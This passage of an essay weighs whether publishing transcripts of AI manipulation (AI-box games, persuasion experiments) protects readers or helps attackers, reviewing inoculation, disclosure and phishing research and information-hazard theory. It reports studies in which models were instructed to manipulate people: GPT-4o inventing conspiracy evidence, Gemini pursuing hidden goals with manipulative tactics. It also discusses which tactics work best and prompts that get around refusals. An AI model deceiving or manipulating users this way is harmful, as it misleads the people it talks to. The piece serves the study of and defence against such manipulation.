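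The inference is plausible but indirect. Rating a chatbot as convincing is different from saying whether it tried to change your mind, and a study of 53 people could easily miss a modest difference in ratings. The chatbot also always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation. If they are also right that participants were unaware of the chatbot's influence, readers who say they would at least have noticed it are claiming that they would have done better than the participants did.

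### Reading at leisure

Datawitch held out for about four hours as gatekeeper. Two people who take turns typing at 40 words a minute produce at most 9,600 words in that time, which someone who reads 240 words a minute can finish in 40 minutes. The reader sees the same words without the gatekeeper's tiredness or wish for the conversation to end.

Calm people tend to underestimate how differently they would behave if they were tired, frightened or upset, which psychologists call the hot–cold empathy gap. This gap should make readers overconfident that they would have resisted in long and emotional conversations, where the manipulator may succeed mainly by wearing the other person down. It matters less for most laboratory studies of AI persuasion, in which the conversation lasts about ten minutes and the participants are nearly as calm as the readers.

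### Comparing oneself with the victim

The third-person effect, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named in 1983, is the belief that persuasive messages influence other people more than oneself. *Cognitive load, emotional asymmetry, and the third-person effect* (2026), which applies the idea to health misinformation written by AI, traces the effect to egocentric and optimistic thinking. The effect can reverse when being moved by a message is respectable, as with a charity appeal, and people can then report that the message made them think more than it made others think. Falling for a manipulator isn't respectable, so people who read a transcript labeled "manipulation" will probably believe that it would influence others more than themselves.

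*I see a double-edged sword* (2025) similarly found that people believed they used ChatGPT more critically, ethically and efficiently than others did. The size of the gap depended on how much they thought they knew about ChatGPT, not on how much they actually knew. The finding is about skill in using a chatbot, so it is only indirect evidence about resistance to one that is trying to persuade.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a closer test, in which an AI tried to change people's answers to questions in physics, logic and probability. People who rated themselves as more experienced in a subject were more confident and more accurate, but the AI persuaded them just as easily. In probability, they were if anything slightly easier to persuade. A questionnaire designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion was a slightly better predictor.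 With three experiments combined, the AI succeeded about 4 percentage points more often for each standard deviation increase in questionnaire score, although the relationship was weak and inconsistent within single experiments. People who think they are hard to persuade may therefore have some reason to think so, but only a weak one.

The effect of a demonstration depends largely on whether readers see the victim as an ordinary person or an unusually foolish one. The third-person effect predicts that readers will think the manipulation would work on most people but not on them. These readers are overconfident about themselves, but they understand the danger to others, which may be enough for them to support safeguards. If readers instead blame the victim, they will think the manipulation worked only because that person was a fool, and they will learn nothing about the risk to themselves or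 others.

Publishers have some control over whether readers conclude that they would have resisted. They can say who the victim was and how confident the victim had been of resisting, and include several victims who have little in common. Finney's proposal to publish an interview with the gatekeeper before the game would also help, since it is harder to dismiss someone as a fool after reading their sensible reasons for refusing.

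### Being fooled in person

The research that comes closest to the dispute concerns advertisements. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, wanted to make people resist deceptive persuasion without making them distrust persuasion in general. They ran three studies:

- In the first, they gave people a short training in telling legitimate appeals to authority from illegitimate ones. Afterwards, advertisements that used illegitimate appeals were less persuasive, and those that used legitimate appeals were more so.
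- The second tested whether the training lasted. The resistance carried over to advertisements that participants hadn't seen before, persisted over time and appeared outside the laboratory.
- In the third, they added a procedure to dispel participants' belief that deceptive advertising didn't work on them. Resistance was greatest among people who had been through it.

Sagarin and colleagues conclude that people will resist manipulation only once they see that the source is trying to manipulate them unfairly and that they are themselves vulnerable to it. Showing that people in general are vulnerable is not enough, presumably because those who feel invulnerable think they are exceptions.

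A transcript of someone else's defeat makes the manipulator's intent plain, but readers can still believe that they would have resisted. It may therefore lack what made the most difference in the third study. SoundLogic's estimates fit this well, since losing in person changed them much more than hearing about other people's defeats did.

The studies don't show that transcripts are useless, since the training in the first two worked without the added procedure. People can therefore learn something from examples while still thinking they are safe. A conversation of several hours is also very different from a printed advertisement, and Sagarin and colleagues did not test stories about other victims. The studies do give a publisher reason to try fooling readers before explaining anything. The attempt need not be elaborate, because the studies' own materials were brief and written.

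A publisher could test readers with the chatbot that Greubel and colleagues built to promote the worse of two index funds. It could show them the chatbot's sales pitch, ask them to choose a fund, and only then reveal that one was strictly better. Readers who chose the worse fund would have direct evidence that they can be manipulated. Those who chose correctly might become more confident that they can resist, and there could be many of them, since a written pitch is probably weaker than a live conversation. The method would therefore work best with a manipulation that fools most readers even in writing.

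### What secrecy does to the same readers

Withholding a transcript helps only if readers are less overconfident without it, and they may not be. People think they are harder to influence than others are, whether or not they have seen an example. Some of Datawitch's readers thought so without seeing a transcript. Secrecy doesn't remove hindsight bias either, because readers still learn from the announcement how the game ended.

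A transcript's overall effect depends on what its readers believed beforehand. Suppose that 80 of 100 readers are sure they would resist and 20 are unsure. If the transcript makes 5 per cent of the confident readers less sure, that is four people, so it would have to reassure more than four of the 20 unsure readers to increase confidence overall. If 20 readers were confident and 80 unsure, the same rate would make only one person less sure, and reassuring two of the 80 would be enough. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a transcript does most harm among people who already take the danger seriously and least among sceptics, who have little confidence left to gain and were the people Yudkowsky was trying to reach.

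No published experiment appears to have given people the transcript of a successful manipulation and then measured how susceptible they think they are, or how susceptible they turn out to be. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read nothing, only the outcome, the full transcript, or the transcript without its ending. Everyone would estimate their own chance of giving in and then talk to a persuasive AI themselves. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in the estimates, about half the average size of hindsight bias, would take roughly 400 people in each group. Studies of AI persuasion regularly recruit that many.

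Using language models in place of human readers would be cheaper but probably misleading. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether a reply in an online debate would change the view of the person who had started the debate. Models missed more of the replies that had changed the person's mind when they judged as outside observers than when they played that person. Human readers think other people are easy to persuade, but the models tended to predict that persuasion would fail when asked about other people.

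## Whether seeing examples makes people harder to manipulate

Reading a transcript of successful AI manipulation could make people slightly better at resisting manipulation while also leaving them overconfident about how well they would resist it. The hope that transcripts protect readers comes from research on inoculation, which psychologists began in the early 1960s. That research mostly used short, simplified examples with a rebuttal, but a raw transcript is usually long and has no rebuttal.

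### How inoculation works

William McGuire, a social psychologist, took the idea from vaccination in 1961. He was interested in beliefs that people almost never hear anyone attack, such as the belief that you should brush your teeth after every meal. People hold these beliefs confidently but have had no practice in defending them, so a decent argument on the other side can do a lot of damage. His remedy had four steps:

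1. The person learns that others may attack the belief and that it is more vulnerable than it seems. This threat gives them a reason to prepare.
2. They read a weakened attack, perhaps a single sentence claiming that too much brushing wears away the enamel.
3. They read a refutation of the attack, or write one themselves.
4. Later, they meet an attack at full strength. By then they have some replies ready and some practice in thinking of new ones.

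*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes a way to teach people to resist misleading AI. Komissarov explains that people need to see an attack fail, because giving them more reasons for what they already believe protects them less.

People who are on their guard can resist persuasion by arguing with the content, doubting the source or objecting to the tactic (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015, *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*). Doubting the source takes the least effort, because the person has only one thing to judge. A warning encourages people to argue back, and it works better if it comes some time before the message, because people then have time to think of counterarguments.

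An inoculation can target either a claim or a technique. Seeing a refutation of the claim that brushing harms tooth enamel prepares people for that claim and perhaps for related ones. People who learn to recognise false urgency can apply the lesson to both insurance sales pitches and requests for passwords. Technique-based inoculation suits AI manipulation better, because nobody can list in advance everything a chatbot might argue. A transcript could support either kind, but readers will probably remember the topic of the conversation more easily than the manipulator's technique.

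### What a raw transcript lacks

A raw transcript shows readers the same manipulation that worked on a real person. They have to work out how to refute it themselves, and those who can probably needed the lesson least.

If the manipulation involved false claims, publishing the transcript can also spread them. Costello and colleagues, whose chatbots argued for and against conspiracy theories, published the conversations online. In one of them, GPT-4o invented evidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and the participant's confidence in the theory rose from 49 to 99 per cent. Someone who reads only that half of the exchange sees the invented evidence without any reply to it.

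An editor can make a transcript work more like an inoculation by shortening it, naming the tactic and rebutting it. The decisive message often looks weak on its own, which makes it less convincing as evidence but useful for inoculation.

### Videos, games and how long they work

In a 2010 meta-analysis that Komissarov cites, Banas and Rains found that inoculation worked across many topics. Inoculated people resisted later attempts to persuade them better than people who had received nothing, by about 0.43 standard deviations on average. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen inoculated person would resist better than a randomly chosen uninoculated one about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if inoculation had no effect.

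In the meta-analysis, refuting one set of arguments protected people about as well against different arguments as against the same ones, so a transcript need not closely match the next attack to help. But resistance did not increase significantly with the amount of threat, the first of McGuire's steps. Frightening readers with a dramatic defeat may therefore add little protection, although in the advertising studies by Sagarin and colleagues, training worked better when participants were fooled themselves.

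Later trials taught far larger audiences to recognise manipulation techniques. In one, Roozenbeek and colleagues showed about 5.4 million people 90-second YouTube ads containing weakened examples of emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating. In a quiz within the next day, viewers were about 5 to 10 per cent better than others at naming the technique. Komissarov puts the cost at about five cents a view. If 5 per cent better means five more correct answers per hundred viewers, teaching each extra person to name the technique cost about a dollar.

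Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, report a bigger effect from a shorter video. They showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 Instagram users in the UK. In a quiz, users who had seen it were 21 percentage points better than a control group at spotting manipulation in a headline, and the effect lasted five months. However, only 806 people took the quiz, and the video also made users more likely to click on a link to learn more, so it may have affected who chose to answer as well as what they knew.

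Both trials measured whether people could recognise a trick, but recognising one doesn't guarantee resisting it. They also tested people on static headlines or short quiz items, whereas a chatbot can switch tactics when someone objects.

Other researchers have used games such as *Bad News*, in which players play someone who spreads misinformation and choose which tricks to use. Afterwards they rate tweets that use those tricks as less reliable. Komissarov reads this research as showing that producing misleading content builds more resistance than just looking at it. If so, reading a transcript teaches people less than taking part, and a publisher might do better to have readers choose the manipulator's next message.

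The five months on Instagram are unusual. In the 2010 meta-analysis, resistance held up over moderate delays but decayed after about two weeks. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises research that followed text, video and game inoculations for about 30 days and tested whether effects fade because people forget the content or because they lose the motivation to resist. Some participants received a booster after ten days, and boosters that refreshed their memory made the effect last longer. A published transcript comes without a booster, and most of its readers will see it in the week it makes the news. The manipulation they need to resist may come a year later.

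### Whether training only makes people suspicious

People can catch more manipulation simply by becoming suspicious of everything. The table shows invented figures for someone judging a mix of manipulative and honest messages.

| | Flags manipulative messages | Flags honest messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| After training that only adds suspicion | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
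| After training that adds skill | 70% | 10% | 60 points |

On a test containing only manipulative messages, people trained to recognise manipulation would score the same as people whose training only made them more suspicious. But the suspicious people are no better at telling manipulative messages from honest ones, and they now reject three times as many honest messages as before. Rejecting honest messages from AI would be a real loss, because AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. Fransen and colleagues describe how one deceptive advertisement can lead people to believe that all advertising is untruthful.

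The reply to this criticism is fairly strong. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that inoculation helped people tell reliable content from unreliable without making them distrust everything. They also cite five less encouraging studies with 7,286 participants. In those, inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it, but made them better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. This makes sense, since true stories can use emotional language too.

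Transcripts of successful manipulation are a bad way to teach people to tell manipulation from honest persuasion, because they contain no honest persuasion for comparison. A publisher could easily fix this by printing an honest attempt to persuade the same sort of person beside the manipulative one.

### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Disclosing a method to the person it is about to be used on works better than most of this training. In the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults give their opinion on one of 60 policies, talk to a chatbot that represented a campaign for it, and then give their opinion again. The conversation lasted between two and six rounds. The chatbot was identical for everyone, and the server running it never received any information about which group a participant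 was in. Only the notices around the chat window differed:

- The control group saw no notice.
- A second group saw a card with an "AI-generated" label for at least ten seconds before the chat, and a banner throughout it.
- A third group saw the same card with more on it. It told them that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it would use facts and expert opinion. It also quoted part of the actual system prompt, including the order to conceal its purpose. Their banner repeated that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion.

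Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the control group and by 13.1 in the group that saw only the label. It rose by 6.3 in the group that saw the instructions.

The label failed even though nearly everyone who saw it remembered it. It gave people no new information, since 98 per cent of the control group also realised they were talking to an AI. People who received the instructions did learn something new, and they argued back more. About 15 per cent of them wrote an explicit disagreement in the chat, compared with 7 per cent of the control group. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative but were not significantly angrier.

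In the statistical estimates, the fuller notice reduced persuasion on all 60 policies. Its effect might be larger if everyone took it in, since about a fifth of the people who saw it could not correctly recall it afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it cut persuasion by 8.6 points among the people it did inform, compared with 6.7 points for the whole group.

This is good evidence that people resist better when they know what a chatbot is trying to do to them. It is much weaker evidence that reading old transcripts helps. Participants who read the card didn't have to recognise anything, because it stated which position the chatbot in front of them would defend. Someone who read a transcript months earlier has to notice, during an ordinary conversation, that it has started to resemble the one they read. The chatbot in the experiment also relied mainly on information, so the card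 may have led people to discount good arguments as well as bad ones.

A manipulator will not volunteer such a notice, so it has to come from someone else, either a regulator who can compel honest disclosure or software that watches the conversation. For this reason, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also warn that the effect may wear off as people get used to the notices, and that they can't tell which part of the card caused it because they tested intent, method and concealment together.

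### Training people against AI persuasion

A trial published a month later suggests that the actual instructions may not have been necessary. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, report two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot that argued about politics, some participants read a short general warning with no examples of manipulation. It said that language models sound confident but make mistakes, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side.

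Across both experiments, the warnings cut persuasion by 48 per cent, with a margin of error from about 37 to 60. Without a warning, the average shift was 8.4 points. In the second experiment, also telling one group which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI. But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether people also became less open to a chatbot that was right, and they note that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on political opinions. *Just the Facts* found no such protection when an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories.

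A general paragraph about AI achieved roughly the same reduction as the real system prompt did in the British experiment. The samples, models and topics differed, so a direct comparison might give a different result. On present evidence, though, protecting people for the next ten minutes doesn't require publishing manipulative material. Neither experiment tested people days or weeks later, when a memorable example might work better than a bland warning.

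Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training, choosing the next word or the better of two answers. The tutorial also shows them some manipulative examples and has them write persuasive messages. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a charity donation, one tried to get money from them without stating a cause, and one recommended hotels, favouring some over others.

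The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent. If half of the comparison group had been persuaded, about 37 per cent of the trained group would have been. The result only just reached statistical significance, and persuasion fell for the charity as well as for the chatbot that resembled a fraudster, which again raises the worry that training makes people resist persuasion indiscriminately. One sign that trained people could tell the two apart was that those who paid gave more to the charity than untrained people who paid ($72 against $63) and less to the fraudster ($43 against $61). These groups were small, and Fan and colleagues did not test the manipulative examples separately from the rest of the tutorial.

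Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that brief warnings during a conversation made people less likely to follow a chatbot's manipulative advice. They also briefed two groups on the chatbot's tricks beforehand, and one of these groups did a drafting exercise as well. People who had no help followed the manipulative advice 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 and 59.3 per cent for the briefed groups and 53.7 per cent for those who received the live warnings.

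Only the live warnings had a statistically significant effect, but each group had just 30 people. The two briefed groups had almost identical results, and in a rough calculation that pools them, their compliance was about three standard errors below that of people without help. Pooling groups after seeing the results makes an effect look somewhat stronger. Still, the briefing probably helped, and the trial is too small to show that the live warnings were better. In one decision, half of the people without help chose a hotel that was both worse rated and more expensive, compared with 13 per cent of those who got the live warnings.

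Requiring people to write a reply to each live warning worked no better than showing them the warning alone. Compliance in the group that had to reply was 63.0 per cent. This result is evidence against the idea that active practice always protects people better. People in the middle of a task may treat compulsory reflection as an obstacle.

The flagging results give a rough idea of how little protection a remembered lesson might offer. Briefed participants flagged about 10 per cent of the manipulative messages, against 4 per cent without help. If a chatbot has half as much effect on people who know it is trying to persuade them, but they notice only one attempt in ten, its average effect falls by 5 per cent. The actual reduction is probably larger, because compliance in the briefed groups fell by more than their flagging could explain. People may become warier even when they can't identify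 the message that made them wary.

As recently as February 2026, Komissarov described inoculation against AI distortion as empirically untested. The newer trials have partly tested it, but all of them used a warning, a briefing or a tutorial rather than the transcript of a real manipulation.

### Correcting people afterwards

Publication might also help people who have already been manipulated, if it shows them what happened. The best evidence comes from Costello and colleagues' first experiment, in which a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them, and had an AI rebut the false claims one by one in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost six points below where it had started. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points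 and fell by 15.4 after the correction. One participant who had become 99 per cent sure of a conspiracy theory about chemicals from aircraft ended at 10 per cent.

Corrections also worked against newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the conspiracy by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for it and argued against it instead, so belief fell by 14 points.

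Full reversal is a better result than one would expect from research on misinformation. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, found that corrections had large effects (1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations) but that much of the misinformation's influence persisted (0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations). More of that influence persisted when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the misinformation. This is worrying for chatbots, because a conversation gives people many chances to come up with such reasons. The participant in the aircraft conversation, for example, went from vague concern to calling on people to stand up to those in power.

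Several features of the conspiracy experiments probably helped the correction work. It came immediately, addressed the claims each participant had heard, and began by admitting the deception. The participants had also been unsure about the theory from the start. A published transcript has almost none of these advantages, because it usually comes out months later and most of its readers were never in the conversation. The finding strongly supports telling people promptly when an AI has deceived them, which testers can do without publishing anything.

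The same experiments show a limit to training people to spot lies. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. Even in the unrestricted experiments, the most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief by about 11 points. The AI could mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Annotated examples therefore need to identify what the manipulator left out as well as any false statements.

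Experience with AI may offer some protection. Frequent AI users moved less in either direction, while people who trusted it moved more. But people choose how much they use AI, so the difference may have nothing to do with what they learned from it.

### Lessons from fake phishing emails

The closest thing to a long field test of learning from examples is the training companies give their staff against phishing. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. In training, the company usually sends out fake phishing emails, and anyone who falls for one immediately sees a page explaining the trick. In theory, this is close to ideal, because the example is realistic, the explanation is immediate, and the employees have just seen that the trick can work on them.

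*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a field test that followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Anti-phishing training did not make them more resistant to later phishing emails and could even make them more susceptible, perhaps because people who have just been trained feel that the matter is dealt with. Warnings attached to suspicious emails did work well.

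*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study at a partner company, suggests why. It found that the training helped by periodically reminding employees of the threat. The content contributed little because employees rarely read it, since they lacked the time and didn't think it would be useful. Employees fell for phishing more from inattention than from lack of knowledge, even those who fell for it most often. Making the training compulsory did not help.

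These findings give reason to doubt that published transcripts will protect the public. If employees won't read a page about a mistake they made a minute ago, few people will study a forty-message conversation between strangers and remember its lessons. The comparison is imperfect because an employee decides about an email in seconds, among dozens of others, whereas a gatekeeper or safety tester concentrates on a conversation for hours. Lack of knowledge may matter more for gatekeepers and testers. Examples are therefore more likely to help people whose job is to deal with a manipulative AI than people who come across one during an everyday task such as booking a hotel.

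Lain and colleagues also found that the minority of employees who recognised an attack helped the company detect new campaigns quickly by reporting suspicious emails. Employees kept reporting over the whole period, and the extra work was manageable. If chatbot users had somewhere to report manipulation, a published example might protect many people who never read it, as long as a few readers recognised the tactic and reported it.

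### Raw or annotated

No trial has compared a raw transcript with an annotated version of the same conversation, so any conclusion has to be inferred from related research, which suggests fairly clearly that annotated transcripts would work better. Inoculation has always included a refutation, and the best results against AI came from telling people about the persuasion just before or while it happened. A raw transcript provides neither. Attentive readers might still learn something from it, but nobody has measured how much, and any false claims in it could do harm.

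Labels that point out a manipulative technique make it look easier to spot than it was, so readers should first see an excerpt without labels and say what they would have done. Several excerpts on different subjects would help readers distinguish the technique from the topic. Including an honest message among them would show whether readers had learned to recognize manipulation or had only become suspicious.

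People will forget even a good set of excerpts, so the products they use also need to carry warnings about the tactics it shows. The people who write those warnings and lessons may well need the full transcript, which testers can share with them without publishing it.

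## What an attacker learns from a published demonstration

Yudkowsky's other reason for secrecy was that people who want to manipulate others could also read a published transcript. How much a published record helps attackers depends on what they can learn from it and what they could already do. The experiments suggest that attackers usually learn very little from a single transcript. Thousands of conversations labelled with their results are more useful, because attackers can train a model on them.

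### Kinds of information hazard

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom, a philosopher, wanted a vocabulary for such risks and did not try to work out how common or serious they are. Four of the types apply to demonstrations of manipulation:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. A working system prompt is a data hazard, and so is a trained persuader model.
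- An idea hazard needs no details. Once one country had shown that a nuclear bomb was possible, others had more reason to try and a better chance of succeeding. The bare news that somebody talked their way out of the box is an idea hazard.
- An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially effective option among things that are already known. An attacker has countless tricks to choose from, and a ranking saves them the search.
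- A template hazard comes from an example that people imitate, sometimes without noticing, as they might imitate a bad role model. A full transcript shows the pace and tone of a manipulation, which a list of tactics leaves out.

Keeping the conversation secret removes the template hazard but not the idea hazard. In the AI-box games, the idea may have been most of what later players needed. Tuxedage won without seeing the conversations that Yudkowsky withheld.

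Most of the tactics in these demonstrations are old, and supporters of release can fairly say that an attacker could find them in a sales manual. The attention hazard, which is the risk of pointing attackers to the most effective known tactics, partly answers this argument. If a manual describes a hundred tactics, a publication that shows which three work best on chatbot users gives an attacker new information.

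Secrecy can create an attention hazard. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls a rather dull book, made it a bestseller. Attackers are presumably more tempted by a secret described as the root password to human beings than by one described as four hours of tiring conversation.

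### What the attacker could do anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. How much attackers gain depends mainly on whether they can understand and apply the knowledge, and whether they would have had it anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from other attackers. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to have worked it out themselves.

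Each part of a publication most helps attackers who have the skill to use it but could not easily have produced it themselves. A finished tool helps people with few skills, whereas a skilled team could have built the tool from a description and gains more from an original insight. For manipulation, a system prompt helps someone who can paste text into a chatbot, and a description of a new training method helps someone who can train models.

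Publication helps defenders only if a fix exists and is easy to distribute. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user, but AI misuse tends to exploit habits that people need. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, though they consider only its effects on security, not the other benefits of open science.

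They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because every researcher in a field could say this. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This question matters a good deal for data that become dangerous only in bulk.

In 2020, few attackers could have built a chatbot that argued well. Now anyone can instruct a model to persuade people, so a publication's uplift is only what it adds to that ability. Teaching an amateur to persuade decently provides no uplift if a chatbot would have done the job better. Some models refuse such instructions, as GPT-5.2 mostly did in the conspiracy experiments, but others don't. A published prompt that gets around one model's refusal may therefore only save the attacker the trouble of switching to another model.

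*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gives a rough measure of how much a better prompt increases persuasion. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points out of 100. A prompt that told the model to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, or 27 per cent more. Other strategies well supported by persuasion research, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. An attacker who reads these results can avoid picking one of those strategies from a textbook. Telling one large model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive.

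Published advice can materially help attackers. But an attacker needs only a one-sentence summary of the result to write a similar prompt, so withholding the exact wording would probably have achieved little. The hazard is mostly that publication draws attackers' attention to the technique.

### Champions who studied the AI that beat them

No one has tested whether fraudsters deceive more people after reading a transcript of AI manipulation. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which very good human persuaders studied an AI that had outperformed them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing leading models with several kinds of human persuader, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed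 it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

The AI moved opinions 6.0 points further than the strongest human persuaders did, even though the humans chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. These persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

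Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also look up what the AI would have said in their place at any point in those conversations. This is more than an attacker could get from almost any publication, because the examples were about the debaters' own mistakes.

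The debaters understood the lesson and tried to follow it. Their messages became 19 per cent longer and they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

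| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. The debaters could see that the AI won by supplying more information, but they couldn't type 300 words in a second. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, they absorbed the knowledge but lacked the capacity to apply it. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated individual results for 275 people, and none did better than the AI. The best, a coached debater, was 4.0 points behind.

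A published transcript doesn't help attackers much if the persuasion depended on the AI's speed. Attackers who use an AI already have that speed, and those who work by hand can't match it even after reading the transcript.

This result is limited evidence about attackers, though. The margin of error runs from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 2.5, which would be a 30 per cent improvement on the debaters' original 8.3. World-class debaters also had less to learn than a beginner. Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points, and the best of about a thousand who competed in a tournament moved them by 7.2, so a beginner has room to improve.

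The researchers disabled copying and pasting, which a real attacker would use all the time. Someone with a published script could paste long passages from it and reply much faster than the debaters did. But the same person could paste fresh replies from a chatbot, which would at least answer what the victim had just said.

A more serious limit is that the debaters were learning to argue about public policy, while a manipulation that depends on one well-chosen lie or one badly timed question might be very easy to copy. If Datawitch was right that Ra had exploited a common flaw, their conversation could be one of the few transcripts that would help an attacker working by hand. Testers should probably check whether a transcript's effect came from volume, which a reader can't easily copy, or from a trick that can be described in a sentence.

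How much an attacker gains also depends on how long the effect needs to last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Somebody trying to influence next year's election would lose most of the benefit in that time, but the decline wouldn't matter to a fraudster who wants money today. In the study's donation test, the AI raised the average donation from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Linch points out that these sums are too small to show much about real donations, and guesses that current AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional at persuasion in general. If so, some skilled human attackers may still do better without AI, and they are also the least likely to need a transcript.

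### More manipulation without more success

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test closer to how an attacker would use a published list of tactics. Their 10,101 participants, in Britain, America and India, each considered a public policy, a choice between investments or a choice between food supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to pursue the goal with specific manipulative tactics. In the other half, they left out the tactics and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

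In the conversations about policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8 per cent when it wasn't, but the instructed version was not significantly more successful on any of the four measures of belief and behaviour. In the conversations about investments, the instructed version was better at strengthening a view that someone already held, but no better at reversing a view or getting people to stake money. In those about supplements, it reversed more people's preferences.

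An attacker who turned the list of tactics into instructions would therefore have gained something in two of the three subjects and nothing measurable in the third. Most of the effect came from honest-looking persuasion, which is consistent with the debaters' experience, so the plain list of tactics seems like one of the safer things to publish.

The associations between particular tactics and success are more sensitive. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it turned them against an out-group or made them doubt their surroundings. The attention hazard is that an attacker who took these associations at face value would drop appeals to fear and guilt and concentrate on the other two tactics.

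An attacker would be rash to take the ranking of tactics at face value. The researchers did not assign the tactics at random, so the model may have turned to guilt and fear only after a participant had begun to resist. They also tested many associations without correcting for the number of tests, and they revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The ranking is equally weak evidence for defenders deciding which tactics to warn about.

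*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's announcement, says that the released materials include everything needed to run such studies. Akbulut and colleagues also "aim to publicly release" their data. An attacker could use the materials to compare two manipulative chatbots, but anyone with the money and patience to run an experiment on a thousand people could probably have designed one, and most fraudsters can measure success by how much money they take. The materials are much more useful to other testers. The data could be more useful to an attacker than the materials if they include the conversations together with each participant's answers, since about two thirds of the participants, some 6,700 people, talked to the model.

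### Thousands of conversations and their results

When a person gives in at the end of a long conversation, the transcript doesn't show which message persuaded them, or whether they would have given in to almost anything. People who train models to persuade have the same problem. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, describe rewards based only on the final result as "uninformative about which conversational moves drove success". They try to solve this by estimating a simulated listener's state of mind after every turn.

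An attacker could also compare tactics across many conversations. They would need roughly 700 conversations with each tactic to tell one that works 15 per cent of the time from one that works 10 per cent. A single success is almost useless for this purpose, and so is a collection of only successes, because it doesn't show how often the same tactics fail.

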